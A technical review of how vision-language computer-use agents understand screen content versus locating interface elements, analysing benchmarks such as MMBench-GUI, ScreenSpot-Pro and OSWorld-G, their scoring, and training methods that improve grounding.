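# Locating interface elements versus understanding screen content in vision-language computer-use agents

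## What understanding a screen and locating an element mean, and how each is tested

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by looking at the screen and issuing actions such as clicks and keystrokes. The screen shows a graphical user interface (GUI), made up of the windows, buttons, icons, menus and text fields that a person would use to operate the same software. Most such agents run on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text.

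A computer-use agent needs two abilities. Content understanding means answering questions about what a screen shows and what its parts do, without having to locate anything. Element grounding means turning an instruction about an interface element into that element's position on the screen. A person who knows which button saves a file can almost always point to it, but tests that score the two abilities separately have found models that answer most questions about a screen correctly and almost never give the right position. Researchers disagree about why. The models may be better at reading screens than at locating elements, they may misinterpret what they have to find, or the scoring may create part of the gap.

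### From an instruction to a click

Until about 2024, most agents did not need to point to a location on the screen. They picked elements from structured text, such as a web page's HTML or the accessibility tree (the list of on-screen elements that an operating system keeps for screen readers). Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued in *SeeClick* that this approach had three problems. Many iOS and desktop programs don't expose such text. Where the text is available, it is long and leaves out layout, images and icons. Each platform also has its own format, so each needs its own agent design. Their agent, SeeClick, worked from screenshots alone.

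An agent that receives only pixels has no list of element positions, so it has to predict them itself. Cheng and colleagues called this ability GUI grounding and defined it as predicting an element's location from a screenshot and a description of the element. SeeClick output the location as ordinary text, such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", where the numbers are fractions of the screen's width and height.

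A screen from *MMBench-GUI*, a test by Wang, Wu and colleagues, shows the Advanced Search dialog in Zotero, a program for managing bibliographic references. The dialog has an unchecked checkbox labeled "Search subcollections". If a user wants every item on some topic, including items in nested folders, the agent has to understand that this box needs to be checked, and then click within a strip of screen 24 pixels high.

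There are two common ways to build an agent that does both. The first splits the work between two models. A planner, usually a general-purpose model, looks at the screenshot, decides what to do next and writes a short instruction ("tick the 'Search subcollections' checkbox"). A grounder, usually a smaller model trained mainly to locate interface elements, takes the instruction and the screenshot and returns coordinates. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, built such an agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner and their own model, Jedi, as the grounder. The second way is to train a single model for both planning and grounding. Wang and colleagues call the split design modular and the single model a native agent. Some models can serve in either design, such as the one Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) released in *OS-ATLAS*,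 which runs as a grounder under a planner or as an agent on its own.

The agent's design affects how much an outsider can learn from a wrong click. A separate planner writes the instruction in plain words, so anyone can check whether it named the right element. A native agent may never write the instruction out. Xie and colleagues' definition allows for this, since the instruction for each step may be explicit or implicit in the user's request. When the instruction is unwritten, an outsider can't tell from the click alone whether the agent chose the wrong element or chose the right one and missed it.

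### Tests of pointing, 2024 to 2026

Cheng and colleagues also built ScreenSpot, the first test devoted to element grounding. It has 1,272 instructions, by the count in *GUI-Actor* (2025), on screenshots from iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and the web. An annotator drew a rectangle around the single target of each instruction, and a model passes the item if it clicks inside the rectangle. OpenAI's GPT-4V, a leading general-purpose model at the time, passed 16.2% of the items, and SeeClick passed 53.4%.

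Wu and colleagues found annotation errors in about 11.32% of ScreenSpot's samples. They corrected these and released the result as ScreenSpot-V2, with the same number of items. Scores on the original version therefore partly reflect annotation errors.

In *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead objected that ScreenSpot was too easy. Many of its screenshots were crops from a larger screen, and its targets took up 2.01% of the image on average. For ScreenSpot-Pro, they had experienced users of 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, capture whole high-resolution screens during their normal work. The benchmark has 1,581 items, and the average target covers 0.07% of the screen. The best model they tried, OS-Atlas-7B, located 18.9% of the targets. Xie and colleagues list 85.1% on ScreenSpot-V2 for a model of the same family and size.

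Xie and colleagues thought that ScreenSpot-Pro inflated the difficulty by using resolutions that few people use. Their test, OSWorld-G, has 564 items on screens of ordinary size. Its difficulty comes from the tasks, such as placing a cursor between two characters or picking the right close button out of several. In 54 items, the right response is to refuse because no element matches the instruction, as when the instruction is to open Firefox and there is no Firefox icon on the screen. Every item also has a second wording for a reader who doesn't know the software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" becomes an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar.

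Models have since become good at much of this. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (July 2026) gives its 27-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot-V2 as 97.5%, so that test is now of little use for comparing good models. The same model scores 78.5% on OSWorld-G with the simpler wordings and 76.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, or 81.5% when allowed to zoom in. *MHVF* (2026), a paper on search methods for grounding, lists ScreenSpot-Pro results ranging from 31.0% for OS-Atlas-7B with repeated zooming to 87.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The higher figure comes from *GUI-Lens* (2026), a procedure in which the model crops the screenshot in stages before it answers. VenusBench-GD, a newer test, mixes plain location with items that require reasoning or a refusal, and the best model in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) scores 80.1% on it.

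All of these test pointing. If a model fails an item on ScreenSpot-Pro, the score alone can't show whether it understood the screen. Finding out requires asking the model questions about the same screens, which is the main reason MMBench-GUI is useful here.

### The four levels of MMBench-GUI

*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025; CVPR 2026) divides 8,123 items into four levels. Level 1 tests content understanding with multiple-choice questions, and level 2 tests element grounding. Level 3 has 719 tasks that an agent carries out within a single application, such as setting the brightness of an image to 40 in the image editor GIMP. Level 4 has 248 tasks that span several applications, such as working out the time between two dates in a calculator and saving the answer in a text file. At levels 3 and 4, a program checks the final state of the machine, and an agent's success rate is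 the share of tasks it completed.

Levels 1 and 2 use still screenshots, and Wang and colleagues reused the level 1 screenshots for level 2. They gave the models no accessibility tree or other aid. Wang and colleagues list one earlier test, UI-Vision, that also has both questions and grounding items, but it covers desktop software only. MMBench-GUI spans six platforms:

| Platform | Level 1 questions at each of three difficulties | Level 2 basic instructions | Level 2 advanced instructions |
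|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 271 | 271 | 272 |
| macOS | 84 | 345 | 346 |
| Linux | 196 | 191 | 196 |
| iOS | 115 | 314 | 330 |
| Android | 307 | 356 | 335 |
| Web | 221 | 310 | 308 |
| Total | 1,194 | 1,787 | 1,787 |

Level 1 has 3,582 questions across three difficulties. A model's overall scores at the two levels are averages over quite different mixes of platforms. macOS supplies 7% of the level 1 questions but 19% of the level 2 grounding instructions, so being good on macOS raises a model's overall score more at level 2.

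### Level 1: questions about a screen

Models wrote nearly all of the level 1 material. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote one easy, one medium and one hard question about each screenshot, each with four to six options, a single correct answer and an explanation. Its instructions ruled out trivia such as the color of a button, unless the color meant something. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked every question against the screenshot and fixed the faulty ones, and o3, another OpenAI model, checked them again. Finally, people checked only a sample of the questions.

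A real item marked "hard" is about a calendar program. It has a right-click menu open, and the model must choose which of five actions the menu offers (the answer is "Show this only"). For the Zotero screen, a question of the same kind might run as follows. It is an illustration and not an item from the test:

*What should the user change in this dialog so that the search also covers folders inside the selected one?*
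A. Add a second search condition. B. Tick "Search subcollections". C. Save the search. D. Clear the current conditions.

The answer is B. A model needs to know what a subcollection is and what an unchecked box means, but not where the box is on the screen, and the options already include the label.

Wang and colleagues had annotators check 900 of their 3,582 questions. The annotators accepted 85.77% unchanged, made small edits to 4.78%, and rejected 9.45% because the question was ambiguous or had more than one plausible answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had already filtered out most problems. That seems too generous, because the sample came from what they call the final pool and covered only a quarter of the questions. If the remaining questions resemble the sample, some 250 of them have the same defects, and even a model with perfect understanding would get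 some of those wrong.

The scoring needs more care than it first appears to, because a level 1 score is not the percentage of questions that the model got right. Each correct answer earns a credit α that depends on the number of options *m*:

α = (*m* − 1) / *m*

A correct answer earns 0.75 if the question has four options, 0.80 if it has five and 0.833 if it has six. A wrong answer earns nothing. This is meant to give more credit where a lucky guess is less likely. A platform's score is the sum of these credits divided by its number of questions, and the overall score weights each platform by its share of the questions. Even a model that answered every question correctly would score between 75 and 83.3 out of 100, depending on how many questions have four, five or six options.

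Published scores have to be read with that in mind. Wang and colleagues report a score of 60.16 for GPT-4o on the easy questions. If every question had six options, GPT-4o would have answered 60.16 / 0.833, or about 72%, correctly. If every question had four, it would have answered 60.16 / 0.75, or about 80%, correctly. The actual percentage should be between these two, so GPT-4o understood the screens considerably better than a score of 60 suggests.

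The open model InternVL3-72B has a published score of 83.57 on the easy iOS questions, which is higher than the printed formula allows. With at most six options per question, the maximum is 83.33, and a model can reach it only if all 115 questions have six options and it answers every one correctly. Rounding can't explain the difference. Either some questions have more than six options or the actual scoring departed from the formula. The conversion for GPT-4o relies on the same formula, so it may be wrong if the scoring was different.

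Claude 3.7's score is also odd. It presumably understood the screens well enough to write the questions, yet it scored 39.08 on the easy ones, which works out at 47 to 52% correct. The reviewing models may have changed some answers. Wang and colleagues also found some replies hard to parse and wrote text-matching rules to extract the chosen letter. If those rules failed on some of Claude's replies, its score would understate what it understood.

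### Level 2: instructions to locate an element

For level 2, people drew a rectangle around each target and labeled the target as text or icon, the steps that matter most for scoring. Claude 3.7 then received the screenshot with the target marked by a red box and arrow, a close-up of the same area and a rough description. It used these to write three versions each of a basic and an advanced instruction. A basic instruction describes the element by its appearance and position. An advanced instruction describes it by its function or the user's purpose, without visual or positional words, and models generally do worse on these. Annotators reviewed the candidates and kept one of each kind.

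For the Zotero checkbox the two instructions are:

- Basic: "An unchecked checkbox labeled 'Search subcollections' in the Advanced Search dialog box."
- Advanced: "Enable the option to include subcollections in your Zotero library search."

The advanced version doesn't mention a checkbox, a label or a dialog. It does keep the word "subcollections", which appears on the screen, so a model could narrow down the target considerably by matching that word alone. Some advanced instructions have no such clue. One sample given to Claude as a guide was "Search some latest posts", for what looks like a search field or a magnifying-glass icon.

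Human review was heavier here than at level 1. Annotators edited about 35% of the candidate instructions and replaced another 4.3%, often because the wording fitted several similar elements or was vague about location. The rectangles needed less work. In a random subset of 536 screenshots, agreement on whether the rectangle was in the right place was above 98.7%. The level 2 items are probably cleaner than the level 1 items, since a person looked at every instruction. Basic and advanced instructions are closely but not completely paired by element, since the table lists 314 basic and 330 advanced instructions for iOS, and 356 basic and 335 advanced for Android.

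Scoring follows ScreenSpot. A click is correct if it falls inside the one rectangle annotated for the target, a rule known as box scoring, which *GUI-Lens* still used in August 2026. The file for the Zotero item gives the rectangle as [0.3406, 0.4231, 0.4182, 0.4454], meaning the left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the screen. The screen measures 1920 by 1080 pixels, so the conversion goes:

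- left edge: 0.3406 × 1920 ≈ 654
- top edge: 0.4231 × 1080 ≈ 457
- right edge: 0.4182 × 1920 ≈ 803
- bottom edge: 0.4454 × 1080 ≈ 481

That is a strip 149 pixels wide and 24 high, presumably the small square and its label. It covers 0.17% of the screen, well below the ScreenSpot average and somewhat above the ScreenSpot-Pro average. A click at its center, (728, 469), passes, but a click at (645, 469) fails because it is nine pixels too far left. That miss counts as much against the model as a click in the opposite corner of the screen.

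Level 2 has no credit factor, so a perfect model scores 100. Guessing adds almost nothing to the score, because a random click would land in the Zotero rectangle about once in 580 tries. At level 1, a model that guesses every answer scores between 14 and 19 points, and a perfect model scores only 75 to 83. The difference between a model's level 1 and level 2 scores therefore has no clear meaning.

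## The view that models read screens better than they can point at them

In MMBench-GUI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 60.16 on the easy content questions and 2.87 on element grounding. Claude 3.7 scored 39.08 and 4.66. Wang and colleagues took such scores to mean that general-purpose models plan and reason well but inherently cannot locate interface elements accurately. On this view, a model often identifies the right element and errs only in giving its position. There is some dispute over the near-zero scores, because a scoring program that assumes the wrong coordinate frame (the scale of a position, such as screen pixels or pixels of a resized image) will mark accurate clicks as wrong. This happened with GPT-5 in *GUI-Primitives* (2026) until the researchers rescaled its answers.

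### Scores that part in both directions

GPT-4o's two scores are weak evidence by themselves. Even if they were on the same scale, element grounding might simply be the harder task, in which case any middling model would do worse at it. Comparing models with each other inside each level avoids both problems. Six models took both tests:

| Model | Content understanding, easy questions | Element grounding |
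|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-72B | 79.15 | 72.20 |
| Qwen-Max-VL | 68.15 | 58.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.98 | 41.83 |
| GPT-4o | 60.16 | 2.87 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 40.18 | 74.25 |
| Claude 3.7 | 39.08 | 4.66 |

UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a specialist model trained mainly to operate interfaces, has the best grounding score of all the models and nearly the worst content score. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose model, scores 27 points higher on content and 32 points lower on grounding. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also leads on the hard set of questions, scoring 64.56 to UI-TARS-72B-DPO's 35.78.

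Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If one patient understands speech but can't produce it, and another produces it but can't understand it, neither ability can just be a harder version of the other. Likewise, if grounding were content understanding plus extra difficulty, the model that answered the questions better should also have been better at grounding. So the two scores must depend at least partly on different things.

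The pattern doesn't show what those things are, but training is the obvious candidate. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scores 64.32 on grounding, compared with 33.85 for the original model. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger scores only 41.83, so training on interfaces improved grounding much more than size did. That training may also have weakened other abilities. Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, tested both 7-billion-parameter models on scenes from a puzzle game, The Incredible Machine 2. UI-TARS did worse than Qwen2.5-VL on most of the questions about how the game's objects behave.

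A more mundane explanation for UI-TARS's low content score is the format of its answers. Triebel and his co-authors couldn't get UI-TARS-1.5-7B to draw a box around an object. Whatever they asked, it returned a single point, the format it was trained to use. If the larger model is just as inflexible, it may have answered some multiple-choice questions in a form that didn't fit MMBench-GUI's text-matching rules.

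The dissociation also depends on one specialist model, UI-TARS. Without it, the other five models rank in almost the same order on both tests, and only GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 swap places at the bottom. InternVL3-72B, also a general-purpose model, has the highest content score and comes within about two points of the best grounding score. The word "inherently" is therefore hard to defend, since some general-purpose models of 2025 located elements well and others did so badly.

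Another gap in the argument is that the level 1 questions and level 2 instructions cover the same screens but not the same elements. GPT-4o could answer a question about a dialog correctly and still not know which control an instruction referred to. Showing that a model knew the target but failed to express its position requires examining how it produces a position.

### How a screenshot becomes a pair of numbers

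Most of the models in these tests go through the following steps:

1. Software shrinks the screenshot to a size that the model accepts.
2. A vision encoder cuts the smaller image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing what is in it. A positional code records where the patch was.
3. The language model processes these vectors together with the words of the instruction.
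4. It writes the position as text, one token (a short piece of text, often a digit) at a time, for example "x=523, y=217".
5. Software reads the numbers, scales them back up to the real screen and clicks there.

Steps 1 and 2 already make small targets harder to locate. Suppose a screen 3840 pixels wide is shrunk to 1280, so that a 24-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels across. In *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one of their models with an encoder called SigLIP-SO400M-14, where the 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. The icon would fill about a third of one patch (64 of 196 square pixels), and the patch would cover a square 42 pixels wide on the original screen.

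Finding the right patch is therefore not enough. If the icon can lie anywhere relative to the grid, a model that can only click the centers of patches could hit it about 33% of the time, because the chance that the icon contains a patch center is 8/14 horizontally times 8/14 vertically. To do better, the model has to work out from the vectors where the icon sits inside a patch or which patches it spans.

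Step 4 adds a different difficulty. A patch's positional code is the only record of where it was, and the model has to turn that code into digits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't show the model how the two correspond. The model has to learn the conversion from examples, and what it learns tends to work for the screen sizes in those examples and fail on larger ones.

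The usual training signal doesn't help much with this. *Decoupling What from Where* (2026) writes it out for click coordinates. Leaving aside a term for extra information such as the type of action, the quantity that training tries to make small is:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, s, g)

Here *s* is the screenshot, *g* is the goal, and the *y*'s are the tokens of the correct answer. For each correct token, the formula adds a penalty that depends only on the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the correct x-coordinate is 523 and each digit is a token. If the model gives the final "3" a probability of 0.1 and puts the other 0.9 on "4", the penalty for that digit is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and the likely click is one pixel off. If it instead gives the first "5" a probability of 0.1 and puts 0.9 on "9", the penalty for that digit is the same, but the likely click is 400 pixels off.

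*GUI-Actor* raises a related objection, that each training example gives only one target point even though clicking anywhere inside the button would work. Training therefore penalizes the model even for clicks that would have succeeded.

Some direct evidence suggests that models don't treat coordinates as an ordered scale. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at the scores that models gave to each possible digit. When a model chooses "6", "5" and "7" should score almost as high and "1" much lower, but the scores often didn't follow that order. This happened especially when the model clicked near the wrong icon or near nothing recognizable. The disordered scores may have caused the bad clicks, but they could just as well result from uncertainty about which icon to choose.

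### What happens when researchers repair one link

Each of these weak links has its own remedies, and how much a remedy helps gives some idea of how much that link matters.

Zooming in makes tiny targets easier to locate. *R-VLM* (Park, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has the model draw a rough box around the target, crops the screenshot around that box, enlarges the crop and has the model locate the target again. It zooms in more when the first box is smaller. In the earlier example, a crop 640 pixels wide, enlarged to 1280, would show the icon at 48 pixels, more than three patches across. The method works without further training, though Park and colleagues also trained their model on such crops. Zooming and a change to the training signal together raised accuracy 13 points above SeeClick's on ScreenSpot and AgentStudio, another collection with grounding items.

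Zooming is an imperfect test of the view, however, because a crop both enlarges the target and removes most of the elements that the model might have confused with it. Either change could raise the score. The second look also can't succeed if the first box is in the wrong part of the screen.

Park and colleagues' other change was to give near misses some credit. They measured how well two boxes match by their overlap, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. (They used a generalized version, GIoU, that can also tell near from far when boxes don't touch.) During training they added several random boxes close to the correct one, each with a weight of

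w = 1 + ½ log(GIoU)

With natural logarithms, a box that scores 0.9 against the correct one gets a weight of 0.95, and a box that scores 0.5 gets 0.65. Training therefore treats a slightly shifted box as nearly right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar idea for single numbers in the Phi-Ground model. Its training assigns weights to number tokens based on their distance from the correct value, and accounts for whether a digit stands for tens or hundreds.

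Their own remedy, called RULER, helps the model convert positional codes to digits. They insert extra tokens into the input, like labels on the gridlines of a map. Each token has the positional code of a patch and gives that patch's pixel coordinate. The model can then copy the nearest label and add a small correction. With a label at every eighth patch and patches of 14 pixels, the correction never exceeds 112 pixels, however large the screen.

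The gains were modest. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data with and without the labels, and the labels raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 37.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 86.8% to 87.7% on ScreenSpot. Their introduction gives the ScreenSpot-Pro improvement as 31.1% to 37.2%, but 31.1% is the score of a different model, UGround-V1-7B. If converting positions to digits were the main limit on Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy, explicit labels would probably have raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score by more than 2.6 points, unless the model made poor use of them.

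*GUI-Actor* gets rid of the digits altogether. Where the model would have written coordinates, it writes a special token, and an added output head compares the vector of that token, *z*, with a vector *zᵢ* for each patch:

aᵢ = exp(z·zᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(z·zⱼ / √d)

The result *aᵢ* is patch *i*'s share of the attention, and *d* is the length of the vectors. The model clicks on the patch with the largest share. In training, every patch that touches the target's rectangle counts as correct, so the model no longer has to hit one arbitrary point.

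Such a head can only locate a target to the nearest patch. The later *GUI-JEV* (2026) first picks a patch and then one of 64 cells inside it. In the running example, a cell would be under 2 pixels wide in the shrunken image and about 5 pixels wide on the real screen. *V2P* (2025) found that attention often leaks into the background or spreads evenly over the target, and it uses a training signal that penalizes attention outside the target and rewards a peak at the target's center.

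*GUI-Actor* compares a model that locates targets by selecting an image patch, using a new head, with one that writes out a point as digits. Both versions used the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and the same training data. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which has large screens, the patch version located 40.7% of the targets and the digit version located 15.6%. On ScreenSpot, where targets are larger, the figures were 88.3% and 85.1%. This is roughly what one would expect if models point poorly because of the patches and the conversion to digits.

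A second experiment in *GUI-Actor* is the best evidence I know of for this view's central claim, that the model has already found the target when it outputs the wrong coordinates.

The researchers froze all of Qwen2-VL-7B's weights and trained only the new head. The unmodified model located 1.6% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro and 55.3% on ScreenSpot. With the new head, it located 22.9% and 73.5%. Because the main model hadn't changed, its vectors must already have contained enough information to locate many targets whose coordinates it couldn't express in digits. Zhou (2025), in *GUI-AIMA*, cites an earlier method, TAG, that located targets from a model's existing attention without any training.

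However, the head has 103 million parameters, including a layer that relates patches to each other, and was trained on about a million screenshots, so it may hold some of the knowledge about which element fits which instruction. The combination also still missed 77% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, so writing coordinates as digits can't have been the only obstacle.

Newer base models also seem to gain less from the change. In *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 100,000 examples and averaged each version's scores over five grounding tests. The version that wrote digits scored 61.6%, and the version that picked a patch scored 65.3%. A third version, which narrowed its attention in four steps from the whole screen to a group of elements and then to the target, scored 68.1%. The 3.7-point gap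 between digits and patches is much smaller than the 25 points in *GUI-Actor*, though the tests and the data differ. One likely reason is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was already much better than its predecessor at writing coordinates. According to *GUI-Actor*, it scored 27.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro before any such training, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor.

### Both abilities on the same material

In the puzzle-game test by Triebel and colleagues, much as in MMBench-GUI, the models that named objects best were not the ones that located them best. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini were the best at naming objects, but their boxes overlapped poorly with the correct ones, though they were usually close by. Both models rounded their coordinates to the nearest ten, which prevents a tight box however well a model sees the object. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-235B drew better boxes but were worse at naming,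 though the test had only 40 items of each kind. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also missed some objects completely, which Triebel and colleagues attribute to a failure to recognize them, so even in this test some location errors began with a failure to identify the object.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *See, Plan, Snap*, made the comparison in Scratch, a children's programming language in which users build programs by dragging blocks together. They wrote 200 questions about whether two blocks in a screenshot are connected, whether a partly hidden block is present, and what value a field contains. GPT-5 answered 90.5% of these correctly, but on 60 tasks that each need a single drag, it succeeded on 23.33% at the first attempt and 35% within three attempts. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B answered 77.5% of the questions correctly and completed 26.67% of the drags at the first attempt.

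The same pattern held when agents built whole programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.31% of 83 tasks using text commands such as "add block", while the best agent using the mouse and keyboard completed 14.46%. However, agents using text commands received a written description of the program instead of a screenshot, so this larger gap is between programming and operating the interface, and it provides little evidence about how well models read screens.

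Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is precise execution, especially where to drop the block, rather than perception. GPT-5's results support part of that conclusion. When they gave it the correct starting point, it began nearly every drag correctly but ended only 30% of them in the right place.

But in another of the study's experiments, the models received written rules for handling Scratch's blocks, and GPT-5's first-attempt success rose from 23.33% to 31.67%. The share of drags that ended in the right place rose from 32.5% to 43.9%. Written rules can give a model information about where a block should go, but they can't sharpen an encoder's patches or change how the model converts positions into digits. So part of the failure was not knowing the right spot, which the 200 questions didn't test. The Scratch study is good evidence that a model can describe a screen correctly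 and still fail to act on it, but weaker evidence that aim is the reason.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, tried to separate these steps. Their test has no interfaces in it. Each image is a grid of nearly identical characters, emoji or pieces of pixel art, with a few odd ones among them, and the model answers with a count or with the row and column of each odd cell. In one experiment, three models had to count all the odd cells, click all of them, and then click only those inside a region marked on the image:

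| Model | Count all odd cells | Click all odd cells | Click only those in a marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 67.1% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 86.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 91.8% | 84.3% |

Qwen3.6-Plus loses 13.2 points when it goes from counting to clicking, and another 29.4 when it has to limit its clicks to the region. The other two models follow the same pattern. If giving positions were the main difficulty, the first drop should be the larger one. Wang, He and colleagues therefore attribute the second drop to rebinding the coordinates to the current task, by which they mean working out which of the cells the model has found now count as targets.

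To check this, the researchers had models count and click odd cells in the same region of the same image. When Qwen3.6-Plus counted correctly, it clicked the right set of cells only 52.7% of the time. In regions with no odd cells, it usually clicked something even after correctly answering zero, and gave the required empty answer just 18.3% of the time. Poor aim can't explain those errors, because there were no targets. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, clicked correctly in 95.8% of the regions it had counted correctly, so its gap had nearly closed.

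ROSE is evidence against the idea that when a model sees the right things but acts wrongly, the error must be in its pointing. However, ROSE probably understates how hard it is to convert a location to coordinates on a real screen, because a correct answer requires only a row and column number, not a point inside an 8-pixel icon. The marked region also gives the model more to interpret, so some of the second drop may come from misreading where the region ends.

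## The view that misses come from misinterpreting the instruction

On this view, many grounding failures happen because the model misinterprets the instruction and aims accurately at the wrong element. The model can click a button when someone describes it, but can't work out which button serves a stated purpose. More explicit instructions from a planner would help such a model, while better aim wouldn't help much. In the ROSE experiments, models that had found the odd cells often chose the wrong ones to click, and something similar may happen on real screens.

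### The same screens with different wording

The main evidence is the comparison of basic and advanced instructions in MMBench-GUI, which changes the wording but keeps the same screens, targets and scoring rule. A tiny target or a coarse image patch should therefore cause about as many misses under both wordings. Suppose a model hits the Zotero checkbox when the instruction describes it, but misses it when the instruction is to include subcollections in the search. The obvious explanation is that the model failed to connect the second instruction to the checkbox.

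In the supplement to the CVPR 2026 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues give scores for 22 more models, and 20 of them did worse with advanced instructions on every platform. The best overall was GTA1-72B, a specialist model with 72 billion parameters:

| Platform | Basic | Advanced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 88.93 | 66.91 | 22.02 |
| Web | 94.84 | 79.22 | 15.62 |
| Linux | 70.16 | 54.59 | 15.57 |
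| macOS | 89.86 | 77.75 | 12.11 |
| iOS | 95.54 | 88.18 | 7.36 |
| Android | 96.35 | 91.55 | 4.80 |

Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of hits. On Windows, GTA1-72B hit 241 of 271 targets with basic instructions and 182 of 272 with advanced ones. On Android, it hit 343 of 356 and 325 of 355. (The supplement lists 335 advanced Android instructions, but no whole number of hits out of 335 gives 91.55%, so 335 is probably a misprint.) Across all six platforms, the model's accuracy fell from about 90.8% with basic instructions to 78.5% with advanced ones.

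The two sets aren't perfectly paired, so some of the drop may come from unmatched items. The one extra instruction on Windows can't matter, but iOS has 16 extra advanced instructions. If GTA1-72B missed all of them, it hit 291 of the other 314, or 92.7%, and the drop on the paired elements would be 2.9 points instead of 7.4.

Even with perfect pairing, the subtraction gives only a net figure. Let *b* be the number of targets that the model hits only with the basic instruction, and *c* the number that it hits only with the advanced one. Treating the Windows sets as paired,

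*b* − *c* = 241 − 182 = 59

GTA1-72B missed 30 targets with basic instructions, so *c* is at most 30 and *b* is between 59 and 89. So for between 22% and 33% of the Windows targets, the model could hit the element when the instruction described it but not when the instruction gave its purpose.

Measuring the drop in percentage points also exaggerates the difference between Windows and Android. The share of misses tripled on Windows, from 11.1% to 33.1%, and more than doubled on Android, from 3.7% to 8.5%. The wording clearly mattered on Android too, but the model missed so rarely there to begin with that the drop in points was small.

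The subtraction is useless for a model that misses nearly everything. Wang and colleagues report that advanced wording cut GPT-4o's mean accuracy by nearly 40%, but that was a drop from only about 3.7% to 2.3%, averaged over the six platforms.

### What the drop mixes together

Some of the drop comes from models failing to infer what an element does, as the view predicts. For example, one of the sample instructions Wang and colleagues gave Claude was "Type in text to discover related content", and to follow it a model has to infer that it describes a search field.

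Some misses may come from missing knowledge. A model that doesn't know what Zotero calls a subcollection could reason well and still pick the wrong control. Annotators were supposed to ensure that finding the target required no outside knowledge, but this rule is hard to apply strictly, since even knowing that a magnifying glass means search is outside knowledge. Larger models usually know more, which might be expected to help mainly with advanced instructions, but GTA1-72B removed roughly a quarter of GTA1-7B's misses on both basic and advanced ones. It gained more points on advanced instructions (6.3, against 3.3 on basic ones), but the smaller model had more room to improve there. On Linux, the larger model was no better with either wording.

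When an instruction is ambiguous, the fault lies with the test. In *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check the quality of several grounding tests. They judged 3.0% of MMBench-GUI's items ambiguous, meaning that the instruction fits several elements but only one counts as correct. In another 2.6%, the rectangle didn't match the instruction at all. They didn't separate basic from advanced items. If all the faulty items were advanced, they would make up about 11% of the advanced set, almost enough to produce GTA1-72B's average drop of 12 points.

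That is the worst case, and at least on Windows it can't explain all the misses. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter model hits 78.1% of the advanced Windows targets, 11 points more than GTA1-72B. So about half of GTA1-72B's 22-point drop came from instructions that another model could follow.

A confound also favors the rival view. Basic instructions often include a position, such as "top-right corner", which indicates roughly where to click as well as what to look for. Advanced instructions omit the position, so a model that interprets them correctly but is poor at locating elements would also lose accuracy.

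Some differences between scores on the two wordings probably have nothing to do with how well a model understands the instruction or locates the element. *POINTS-GUI-G* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general-purpose model, scores 81.9 on basic Windows instructions and 0.0 on advanced ones, with zeros on four other platforms as well. On UI-Vision, a test of desktop software, the pattern reverses, and the same model scores 0.0 on basic instructions and 19.2 on functional ones. A difference in understanding is unlikely to explain this reversal. More likely, the model gave some of its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

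InfiGUI-G1-7B, one of the two exceptions among Wang and colleagues' 22 models, looks like a similar case. They report an overall score of 27.58, with advanced scores above basic ones on five platforms. Zhao and colleagues report 80.8 for a model of the same name, with the usual drop from basic to advanced on every platform. Researchers should check the raw answers before attributing a large drop to misinterpretation.

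### "Basic" and "advanced" in other tests

Several other tests divide their instructions into easier and harder ones, but they draw the line in different places:

| Test | Easier wording or tasks | Harder wording or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench-GUI | Appearance and position | Function or purpose |
| VenusBench-GD | Type or text, position, appearance | Function, reasoning, refusal |
| UI-Vision | "Basic" instructions | Function, relative position |
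| OSWorld-G | Refined wording that needs no software knowledge | Original wording |

VenusBench-GD has 6,166 items. A basic item may name a menu, give a place such as the lower-left corner, or describe a heart-shaped icon. The 2,707 advanced items fall into three groups. In 700, the instruction gives a function, such as turning on a phone's GPS. Another 1,107 require reasoning about what is on the screen, such as finding the ticket with the third-highest price and the latest departure. The other 900 describe an element that isn't on the screen, and the model must refuse by answering with the coordinates (−1, −1).

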